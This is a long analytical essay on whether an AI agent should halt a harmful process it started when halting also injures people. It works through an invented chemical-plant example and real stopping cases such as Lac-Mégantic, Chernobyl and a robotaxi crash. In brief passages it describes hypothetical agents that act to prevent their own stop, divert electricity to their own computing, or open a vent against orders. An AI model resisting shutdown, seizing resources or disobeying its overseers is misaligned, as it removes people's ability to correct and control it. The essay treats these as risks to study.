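# Whether an AI agent should stop a harmful process it has started when stopping also does harm

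## The decision and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or the controls of a machine. When an agent starts a process that goes wrong, stopping it is usually the obvious remedy. The choice becomes hard when stopping would also injure people and letting the process continue would do permanent harm.

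Four features define the case. The agent itself started the process, meaning the chain of events that will do harm if nothing halts it. That harm is irreversible. There is only one way to halt the process, called the stop. It is a harmful stop, meaning that it also injures people or damages something of value. The alternative is running on, which means letting the process continue to its end.

The problem changes if any one of these features is missing. If the agent also had a harmless way to stop the process, it should use that. If people could repair the harm afterwards, waiting would be a serious option even at a late stage. If somebody else had started the process, the agent would be a bystander deciding whether to step in, and philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters.

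Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe a version of this case in *Corrigibility*, a paper on a related subject. An agent receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. It could let go of its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or it could first take down what it has built, which would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They leave open whether it should do either. They use the example to show how hard it is to define "shut down" for an agent that is already acting in the world, and they do not say what harm the half-finished building would do if work continued.

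### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant and has started a reaction with a 0.7 chance of ending in a toxic release that would injure 20 people. The agent can stop the reaction only by opening an emergency vent, which would injure 4 workers. For simplicity, assume that all the injuries are permanent and about equally bad, and that the vent stops the reaction if it opens in time.

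Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The expected harm is 14 injuries if the process keeps running and 4 if the agent opens the vent, though this comparison leaves out a lot. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and in the standard model an agent takes whichever action has the highest expected number. Anything the function omits has no influence on the action. If the plant agent's function counted only tonnes of product, harm to the 20 people or the 4 workers would not affect whether it opened the vent.

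Process plants are a fair example of the problem because stopping them safely has long been difficult. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running technology, Perez (2026) notes that abruptly shutting down such a plant can cause the release that the operators hoped to prevent. A safe shutdown requires trained people to follow steps in order. Even on an escalator, pressing the red stop button without cause can injure riders.

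The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". A halted system is in a safe state if people can leave it alone without it causing further harm. Perez objects that such requirements rarely include enough detail to settle what counts as a safe state. There is a further gap in the case of the invented plant, which can reach a safe state only by using the vent. The quoted wording covers the plant's final state but doesn't mention injuries caused in reaching it.

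### Harm that nobody can undo, and processes that someone can still halt

A process with irreversible effects may still be stoppable. Lung damage from a toxic gas, for example, may be permanent while the reaction that would release the gas is still easy to halt. The dilemma exists only while stopping can still prevent at least some of the harm. It ends at the point of no return, after which stopping either no longer prevents the harm or does more harm than it prevents. Opening the vent after the gas release would injure 4 workers in addition to the 20 people already hurt. By then, the useful steps left are warning, evacuation and treatment.

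Some harm may already have happened before anyone decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might spread, points out that halting the source can prevent further damage while earlier consequences remain. The plant's release comes all at once, but a slow leak would add to the permanent harm every hour, and stopping it would be worth considering for as long as the harm could still grow.

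What would it take to undo an effect? The most exact answer comes from work on software agents. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deleted public message fails the third condition, because its readers may remember it. An injury at the plant fails the second, because nobody can restore a damaged lung to its earlier state, even with a complete medical record. Effects that nobody can undo call for a compensating action, a later step that cancels or repairs the effect, such as treatment or a refund. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action can be open to compensation and still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives. Reversibility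 and severity are therefore separate, and both matter to the decision to stop. The vent's injuries are as permanent as those from the release, but there are fewer of them.

Effects of this kind are common even in ordinary office software. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call on a five-level scale. They put 203 above the lowest level, and 115 of those in the highest, which they also use for disclosures to outsiders. This proportion is rough because the ratings are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 matched exactly, and the reviewer mostly gave a higher level where the ratings differed. Their experiments also found a smaller problem similar to a harmful stop. If an agent deletes a database table it created, it can wipe out a row that somebody else has since added, even though the database then looks just as it did before the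 agent touched it.

Other papers define irreversibility differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own record of its task, which software can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. It classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost is prohibitive, so an action could count as irreversible because the clean-up is too expensive. The plant injuries qualify on either reading. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends labelling each type of action in advance as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. The advice seems sound, but "pausable", unlike the other labels, fits a process better than an effect. Someone can halt the reaction at the plant, but nobody can undo the effect it is heading for, and a designer who had to pick one label would have to leave out one of these facts.

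An off-switch lets people shut an agent down, but it may have no effect on the process the agent started. Yudkowsky's short 2016 entry *Abortable plans* gives the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink and does so by building tiny self-copying machines. Pressing the shutdown button suspends the AI, but the machines already made may carry on. At the plant, switching off the agent would leave the reaction running with nothing controlling it. From here on, "the stop" means the vent or its equivalent, not the off-switch.

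### Two meanings of "override"

In writing on AI, "override" can mean halting a process that would otherwise continue or acting against an instruction.

Research on intelligent disobedience mostly uses the second meaning. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) starts from a guide dog that refuses to step into a crosswalk because the step would endanger its blind handler, and models this as a formal game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower, who can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, the state of the world doesn't change. The follower does best by obeying every harmless proposal and refusing every harmful one, and the leader can rely on that.

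The result does not carry over to the plant, because refusing is safe only where doing nothing is safe. A dog that refuses to move leaves its handler on the kerb, where nothing bad is happening, but an agent that refuses to open the vent leaves a reaction running. Hornig and Mirsky state that they assume an unchanging environment, and a process already under way breaks that assumption. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) considers a broader idea, in which an agent selectively overrides "commands or default behaviors" for people's long-term good. That is closer to the plant case, where the default is to let the reaction run on.

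An override can mean halting a process or disobeying an order, and an agent can do either or both. If the plant's manager orders the vent open and the agent opens it, the agent halts the process without disobeying anyone. If the manager orders it to keep the reaction going and it opens the vent anyway, it halts the process and disobeys. If it ignores an order to vent, it disobeys without halting anything. An argument for one kind of override is not automatically an argument for the other. Someone may be sure that the vent should open and still think it a bad idea to build agents that open vents against orders. Using "stop" for halting a process and "disobey" for going against an order avoids confusing the two.

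### Three questions

People who argue about such cases often treat three questions as one, even though the answers can differ: which outcome is less bad, what the agent may do, and who should decide.

The first question is about outcomes alone. Answering it requires estimates of how likely the release is, how many people each option would injure and how badly. The answer would be the same if lightning were about to open the vent and no agent were involved.

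What the agent may do is a question about conduct, so a person can accept that 4 injuries are better than a likely 20 and still deny that anyone may injure the 4 to spare the others. Philosophers test this idea with trolley cases, in which someone can divert a runaway tram from several people towards one. Rules for real AI systems can have the same structure. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists a few hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints limit what Claude itself does and do not direct it to prevent such things in general. Anthropic concludes that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's much more dangerous attack. The company calls such implications unattractive but accepts them for the sake of predictability.

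No hard constraint on that list covers venting. In the same passage, Anthropic says that refusal, including simply remaining passive, is always compatible with the hard constraints, though it may conflict with Claude's other values. This matters for the plant because an agent that has already started a harmful process can keep every rule of this form while the process continues and injures people. Anthropic addresses unfinished work separately, comparing Claude to a surgeon who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than walk out in the middle of it. That is good advice, but the agent can follow it only before the reaction starts.

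Who should decide is a question of authority. An agent may answer both earlier questions correctly and still not be the right party to act on its answers. Deference means that the agent leaves the choice to a person instead of acting on its own estimate. Controlling the valve does not settle who should decide because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, a system's technical access may exceed what anyone has authorised it to do. Perez likewise separates the authority to stop a system from the physical possibilities for stopping it, including any collateral harm.

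One proposed rule for allocating that authority does not settle cases where stopping also does harm. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a person should be able to override a machine's refusal of a command that endangers only that person. If the command endangers others, such as workers nearby, the refusal should stand, because those people cannot consent to the risk. At the plant, an order to open the vent endangers the 4 workers and an order to leave it shut endangers the 20, so the agent would have grounds to refuse either one. Nobody could overrule it, and the reaction would continue by default.

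Two further terms, interruptibility and corrigibility, concern people's control over an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. The plant would fail this definition even with a perfectly cooperative agent, because its vent makes stopping unsafe. Corrigibility is a disposition of the agent. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers, including attempts to turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. A corrigible agent would not resist an order to open the vent, but corrigibility does not settle whether anyone should give that order, or what the agent should do if nobody is there to give it.

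### Where the material comes from

The problem has no canonical paper or agreed name. Moral philosophers have written about harming some people to save others and about dangers people have themselves created. Decision theorists have studied irreversible choices. Safety engineers know how to stop dangerous machinery, and computer scientists have worked on undoing what software agents do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies at least two literatures on shutting down AI, one that uses the shutdown problem to motivate concern about existential risk and one that looks for technical ways to make agents shut down properly. Both are mainly about whether an agent will accept being stopped. The law offers little more guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, none of which gives a complete account of how to coordinate a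 stop or what it must preserve.

Conclusions about stopping when it does harm therefore rest partly on analogy, and none of the closest analogies fully matches the case. The guide dog did not start the traffic. Yudkowsky's remedy for the pink car is an abort command that makes the little machines destroy themselves, so stopping hurts no one. The half-finished building is the closest match, but in that case a human has already ordered the shutdown.

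## Working out what a stop would do

Nobody can compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing without knowing what the stop will do. Stopping a car or a saw usually makes it safer, but stopping a larger system often does not, because some of its running equipment keeps heat, pressure, weight or motion under control.

Suppose the reaction in the invented chemical plant gives off heat, and electric pumps circulate water to cool it. If the agent cut power to the whole site, the pumps would stop at once, but the chemicals already in the vessel would keep reacting. They would get hotter, react faster and raise the pressure. Perez writes that abruptly halting a real plant can lead to a runaway reaction, a surge of pressure, or a release of toxic or flammable gas.

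### Four types of stop

Perez sorts stops into four types, each with a model case: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent.

Stopping an escalator takes only a visible button and somebody willing to press it, because the danger is plain to see and stopping is generally safe. Even so, in February 2026 riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once left its stop buttons unpublicised because it worried that pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

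A process plant needs trained operators who follow the steps in order. It also needs several layers of protection in case one fails: operators who respond to alarms, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Engineers call the automatic layer a safety instrumented system. Its sensors detect when a measurement crosses a set limit, and its valves then bring the plant to a defined safe state. Alarms help only if operators recognise the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers in 2014. Alarms had sounded, but operators in the control room attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes.

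On a railway, a stop has to be coordinated because a stopped train is an obstacle for the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can stop there or carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. Passengers also need to know that somebody has heard them. When a carriage filled with smoke at a London Underground station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

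AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent's activity may be spread over models, tools, cloud services and other companies' systems, so halting one part can leave the rest running. A capable agent may also act to prevent the stop, which a train or reactor cannot do. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is halted, the plants take days to return to capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

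One case can belong to more than one type. For example, an agent that runs a chemical plant has to shut it down in an orderly way, and it may also have sent commands that are still waiting in equipment elsewhere.

### The locomotive at Lac-Mégantic

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes in detail a stop that worked as intended and then caused a disaster. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles, shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running. Its engine drove a compressor that supplied the locomotives' air brakes.

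Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The driver tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show that they were too weak. The Board later estimated the forces involved:

| | Braking force (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Needed to hold the train on the slope | 146,700 |
| From the hand brakes | 48,600 |
| From the locomotives' air brakes, engine running | 215,500 |
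| From the locomotives' air brakes when the train began to roll | 97,400 |

Shortly before midnight the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which stopped the engine, and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. This put the fire out and followed the railway's instructions. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) says they had to shut the engine down because oil flowing from it was feeding the fire.

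With the compressor off, air leaked out of the brakes at about 1 pound per square inch per minute. A separate automatic brake system would have braked every car if the pressure had fallen about three times as fast. After roughly an hour, the combined braking force could no longer hold the train on the slope, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the middle of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

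Somebody with the right knowledge could have foreseen this, but nobody at the scene had that knowledge. The railway had sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. Its traffic controller had experience securing trains at Nantes and knew that no engine was running, but assumed that the driver had set enough hand brakes. The firefighters correctly judged what the shutdown would do to the fire, but no one worked out what else the engine was doing.

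### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

The harm at Lac-Mégantic took an hour to develop, but shutting down the reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986 may have begun to make things worse within seconds.

An emergency shutdown, or scram, drives rods into a reactor's core to absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, each of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, the graphite of a fully withdrawn rod sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and as it started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the chain reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

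On most days this would not have mattered much. But that night the operators had withdrawn too many rods, and any extra steam in the core increased the power, which produced more steam. The core was also so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, alarms for a rapid rise in power came on three seconds later, and by 01:24 the operating log recorded that the rods had stuck partway.

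It remains uncertain how much of the disaster was due to the scram. The IAEA's advisers wrote that it "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but they also listed other faults that could have set off an almost identical accident, such as failing coolant pumps or a burst fuel channel. They did withdraw their 1986 conclusion that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. That no longer seemed valid once they knew about the rods.

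Engineers had discovered the effect three years earlier at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief design engineer told the other plants and said that design changes would follow, but he made none. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. In Nuclear Engineering International, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer maintained that the reactor's documentation never mentioned the problem. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the operators could not have known that their emergency stop could speed up the reaction it was meant to stop.

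Testing a stop under ordinary conditions gives limited assurance, because people use an emergency stop when the process is in an unusual state, and the stop's effect may depend on that state.

### The robotaxi in San Francisco

An automated vehicle chose its own harmful stop on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from the investigation reports, counting from the taxi's first contact with her:

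- at 0.23 seconds, its front wheel ran over her;
- at 1.78 seconds, it came to a standstill with her underneath;
- at 1.83 seconds, it started moving again to pull over;
- at 8.8 seconds, it stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

She survived with severe injuries. The taxi was carrying out a manoeuvre its designers had meant as a safety measure. After a collision, it would try to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for a stable, stopped position. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition need not carry the lowest risk.

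The software had misread the accident. Carrier Management (2024) reported that an engineering analysis for General Motors found the taxi had failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own location and which part of it had hit her. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. It stopped when it did only because her legs made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault mode. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. California's motor vehicle department later suspended Cruise's driverless permit. In its order, quoted in a report filed by Cruise (2024), the department said that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

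For a twentieth of a second, the taxi was in a better position than the one it then tried to reach by pulling over. If it had detected the person underneath, pulling over would have been plainly wrong. It hadn't, but it had recently tracked a pedestrian close by and had just hit something. Koopman argues that this should have been enough to make it wait for human approval before pulling over.

### How engineers classify stops

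The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

When a robot arm is holding a heavy load above a workbench, a category 0 stop is the quickest, but the arm may drop the load unless a mechanical brake catches it. A category 1 stop allows the arm to lower the load first. In a category 2 stop, the motors keep holding the load in the air for as long as the power lasts.

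The standard's categories help to explain Lac-Mégantic, although it was not written for trains. The firefighters shut down the lead locomotive in something like a category 0 stop, but the train needed some source of power to stay on. Process plants can avoid this dependence with a fail-safe design, in which losing power or a signal moves the plant towards its safe state. Perez notes that this design is common but that the relevant standard does not require it. The air brakes on the parked locomotives did the opposite and gradually released when they lost their air supply.

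A sequenced shutdown applies the same thinking to a whole installation. Operators might first close the valves that feed in chemicals, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, then lower the pressure, and switch off the pumps last. A different order could do more harm than not starting the shutdown.

A system can still be dangerous after it has been stopped. In 2011 the driver of an iron ore train near Dorée, Quebec, stopped it on a steep slope with the emergency brakes and set the hand brakes. An hour later it rolled away and travelled almost 15 miles, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2013) reported. FreightWaves' *CP refutes faulty brakes as cause of fatal train derailment* describes another train, which a crew had stopped with emergency brakes on a long hill in extreme cold. After a three-person relief crew took over, the train crept forward and later derailed,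 and all three died. Investigators found air leaking from the brake cylinders, though the railway disputed that faulty brakes were the cause. At Lac-Mégantic, the locomotives broke away from the train and came to rest on an upward slope in the eastern part of the town. About 90 minutes later, during the evacuation, the front section rolled back towards the centre.

How an operation is stopped matters under United States law. When a federal court halts a workplace operation because of an imminent danger, the Occupational Safety and Health Act provides for the work to cease "in a safe and orderly manner", and the court's order cannot bar the people needed to do that. Similarly, when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

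Unlike the European requirement for AI systems, these rules also cover how to reach the safe state. They still depend on there being a safe way to stop, and the invented plant, as described so far, has none.

### Questions to ask of any stop

These cases suggest five questions to ask before stopping anything:

- **What does it release?** List whatever the running process is holding back, including things unrelated to the immediate danger, such as the brakes on a burning train.
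- **Whom does it hurt?** Count the people near the equipment and those who depend on its output, such as a population that drinks desalinated water.
- **How likely is it to work?** Ask about the process in its present state, and about what happens if the stop fails halfway.
- **Is there a partial or slower stop?** Look for one that leaves some of the equipment running or puts the steps in a better order.
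- **What state does it leave behind?** Find out how long that state will last and what it depends on. For a software agent, that includes tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent.

The fourth question deserves particular attention, because people may call a stop the only one when it is merely the most obvious. Most of the cases above had a gentler alternative:

| Case | Obvious stop | Gentler alternative |
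|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Halt at once, which can throw riders | Slow to a halt over about 1.5 metres |
| Passenger alarm between stations | Brake immediately | Run on to the next platform |
| Process plant | Cut all power | Shut down in sequence, keeping the cooling on |
| Lac-Mégantic | Shut down the burning locomotive and leave | Shut it down, then start another one |
| Cruise taxi | Pull over | Stay put until remote staff have looked |
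| Chernobyl | Drive in the fully withdrawn rods | Unclear by then; keeping some rods partly inserted beforehand would have helped |

Five of the six cases had a gentler option available at the time. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how common such options are, because accidents with an avoidable cause make better lessons. The gentler option is also not always the right one. The slow escalator stop is meant for ordinary halts, but someone with clothing caught in the steps needs the sudden one.

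Lac-Mégantic is the most instructive of these cases because the firefighters did have to shut down the engine. They also needed another way to hold the train, and there were several. The train had four other locomotives. Two could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the driver had switched them off. Applying the automatic brakes would probably have held the train until morning. Between 18 and 26 hand brakes would have held it without any air pressure, depending on how hard the driver applied them. The railway decided not to send a driver back that night, partly because doing so would have delayed the next morning's departure.

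After the Chernobyl accident, engineers changed the control rods, and IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, records that the automatic shutdown systems on all reactors of this type now respond faster. A stop may be harmful only because of how someone built it, and a redesign may make it safer.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide to emergency shutdown of AI systems, notes that an operator could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader measures may do more collateral damage. It suggests asking which measure, or combination of measures, would halt the incident with the least disruption.

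At the invented plant, the answers can change the expected number of injuries. The earlier comparison gave 14 for running on and 4 for opening the vent, assuming the vent always works. Suppose it works nine times in ten, and a failure leaves the chance of a release at 0.7. Opening it then means 4 expected injuries plus a tenth of 14, or 5.4. If a failed attempt made the release certain, as a badly designed stop might, the figure would be 4 plus a tenth of 20, or 6. Opening the vent still looks better than running on in both cases. But the vent's chance of working only has to be above about 29 percent if a failure leaves the risk unchanged, and above 50 percent if a failure makes the release certain.

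Suppose the agent finds a slower shutdown that injures nobody but works only six times in ten. Used alone, it leaves 5.6 expected injuries, slightly more than the 5.4 from opening the vent. Trying the slower shutdown first and opening the vent only if it fails lowers expected injuries to about 2.2. This plan requires the agent to notice the failure while the vent can still prevent the release.

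## Comparing the two harms while time runs out

Once the agent has estimated what the stop will do, it can compare that harm with the harm of running on. The comparison needs four quantities:

- H, the harm if the process runs on and goes wrong;
- p, the probability that it goes wrong;
- S, the harm that the stop itself does;
- q, the probability that the stop works.

If letting the process continue has probability p of causing harm H, its expected harm is pH. Stopping the process does harm S for certain and has probability q of removing the original danger. If the stop fails, that danger remains, so the expected harm of stopping is S + (1 − q)pH. Stopping is therefore better when S is less than qpH, the harm the stop prevents on average.

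At the invented plant, H is 20 injuries and S is 4. If the vent works 80% of the time, opening it causes 4 injuries and prevents 16p on average, so opening it is better when p is above 0.25. At the original estimate of p = 0.7, opening the vent leads to 6.8 expected injuries, compared with 14 if the process keeps running.

An agent may be able to tell whether p is above 0.25 even if it cannot estimate p exactly. If 0.1 and 0.7 seem equally likely, it can use the average, 0.4, because both expected harms rise linearly with p. Uncertainty about p matters only if the agent can learn more before it has to act.

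### Waiting for a reading

Suppose a pressure reading in ten minutes will show whether the release is coming. By then, venting will injure 6 workers instead of 4 and will work only 60% of the time.

If the reading is good, the agent leaves the vent shut and nobody is hurt. If it is bad, the release is certain unless the vent works. Opening the vent then leads to 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 expected injuries, fewer than the 20 expected if it stays shut. If p is the probability of a bad reading, waiting therefore leads to 14p expected injuries. Opening the vent at once leads to 4 + 4p, so waiting is better when p is below 0.4.

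| Probability of release | Run on | Open the vent now | Wait for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 |

If the probability of a release is 0.3, waiting leads to one fewer expected injury than opening the vent now. Waiting spares 4 workers if no release is coming, and since the probability of that is 0.7, it prevents an average of 2.8 injuries. If a release is coming, the delay raises the expected injuries from 8 to 14, which adds an average of 1.8 injuries after multiplying by 0.3.

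This assumes the reading is always right. If it is sometimes wrong, equally often in both directions, waiting is worthwhile at 0.3 only if the reading is right more than five times in six. If it is right four times in five, waiting leaves 5.4 expected injuries, and the agent should open the vent at once. Waiting is also pointless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the reading was. The information could come from a person instead of a gauge, provided the answer arrives in time.

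### Option value

In economics, "option value" is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open while information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing land, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model, which has two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. By the second period, the planner knows the later benefit of preserving the land, A, and of developing it, B. A planner who has waited can pick whichever is larger, and so expects the average of the larger benefit, E[max(A, B)]. A planner who ignores the coming information expects only the larger of the two averages, max(E[A],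 E[B]). The difference is the option value, which is never negative and does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

A positive option value is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it. Under the full test in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), an agent should act now only if the gain over never acting exceeds the whole value of being able to act later with better information. For the plant at a probability of 0.3, opening the vent now reduces expected injuries by 0.8 compared with never opening it, while waiting for the reading reduces them by 1.8, so the agent should wait. At 0.7, opening the vent now reduces them by 7.2 and waiting by 4.2, so the agent should open it now.

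Waiting is easier to justify in the land model than at the plant. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the planner decided. The planner in their model can also develop the land later on the same terms. At the plant, the agent can still open the vent later, but by then opening it does more harm and is less likely to work.

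The simpler rule people often draw from this work, to prefer the reversible option when in doubt, favours preserving the land but doesn't settle the plant case, because venting and release both cause permanent injuries. Waiting is not fully reversible either, since nobody can recover the ten minutes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, makes the same point about public policy, where the benefits and the costs may both be irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, even the loss of an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working, because time runs only one way.

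When both options are irreversible, the size of each effect matters. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers an invented pollution policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. The government can adopt the policy now or wait ten years to learn how much damage the pollutant does. The unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait, and the lasting damage is a reason to act now. With the same policy cost and uncertainty, waiting is better by $87 million if the pollutant fades by 2 percent a year, but acting now is better by $162 million if it fades by only 1 percent a year.

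In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty about the damage, with the average unchanged, strengthens the case for waiting. The extra value of waiting comes entirely from the outcome in which the damage is small and the government has avoided unnecessary spending. The plant's saving of 2.8 likewise comes from the cases in which no release was coming. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the irreversible cost of acting often has the larger effect in models of this kind. That finding is a poor guide to the plant, where the release injures five times as many people as the vent.

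### Fixing the last moment in advance

Suppose the vent keeps getting worse at the same rate after the first ten minutes. The probability of release that would justify opening it then rises as follows:

| Minutes from now | Injuries from the vent | Chance that it works | Open it only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

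If the agent's estimate stays at 0.7, then until minute 15 opening the vent is better than letting the process run. By minute 20, opening it no longer helps even if the release is certain, so minute 20 is the point of no return. Engineers who knew these figures beforehand could set a commit point, after which the agent normally lets the process continue and turns to warning and evacuating people.

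Airlines already work this way on every takeoff. An accelerating aircraft needs more and more runway to stop, and the crew may have only seconds to react to a problem. So the crew knows in advance a speed called V1, which depends on things such as the aircraft's weight and runway length. One pilot calls out when the aircraft reaches V1, and after that the crew normally continues the takeoff, even if an engine has failed.

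The Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* gives V1 two meanings. It is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway, and the lowest speed from which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The agency objects to the common name "decision speed" because a crew that starts deciding at V1 will start braking too late. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet every second. The official calculation allows the crew at least one second between an engine failure and V1 to recognise the failure.

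The plant's commit point would also need to allow for delays. If the agent takes a minute to interpret its sensors and the vent takes two minutes to open, the agent has to begin by minute 12 to have the vent open at minute 15. Minute 12 is only the latest useful time to begin. At 0.7, the agent does best to open the vent immediately.

The FAA counted 97 accidents and serious incidents between 1959 and 2003 in which a Western-built jet ran off the runway after its crew had rejected a takeoff. Together they killed more than 400 people. In 55 percent of the cases the crew had begun to stop too late, above V1. In about 52 percent the aircraft could apparently have flown, though nobody can be certain how each flight would have ended.

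A later study, *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), covered 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90 percent of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. That figure exaggerates the danger of a late stop, because the sample leaves out late stops that ended harmlessly. Van Es judged the decision to stop wrong in 51 percent of cases from 1980 to 1993 and in 44 percent from 1994 to 2008, after the industry had introduced new training. About a third of the decisions were right in each period, and the rest were unclear.

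Van Es found that in 11 percent of the more recent cases, the crew decided in time, before V1, but braked after it. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, 17 percent of pilots took more than four seconds to react after someone called out an engine failure.

The rule against stopping above V1 has exceptions. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, says that a crew must reject the takeoff if the aircraft cannot get airborne, even though it will probably run off the runway. OPSGROUP, a network of flight operations staff, cites a 2017 MD-83 accident as a case where stopping above V1 was the right decision. A fixed commit point will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, but the argument for it is that hurried judgement does so more often. The van Es figures are consistent with that argument but don't prove it, because they cover only flights that went badly.

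The comparison with the plant is also limited. Continuing a takeoff after V1 is usually safe because engineers designed the aircraft to climb with a failed engine. Nobody has made it safe to keep the plant running, so passing the commit point there means accepting a likely release.

### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Aviation has another rule for stopping, and crews mostly ignore it. An approach to landing is stable if the aircraft has the right path, speed and configuration by a set height. If the approach is unstable, airline rules generally require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3 percent of those. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal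 and Expected Outcome* (2026), a trade-press column, puts the figure at 3 to 5 percent, so little seems to have changed.

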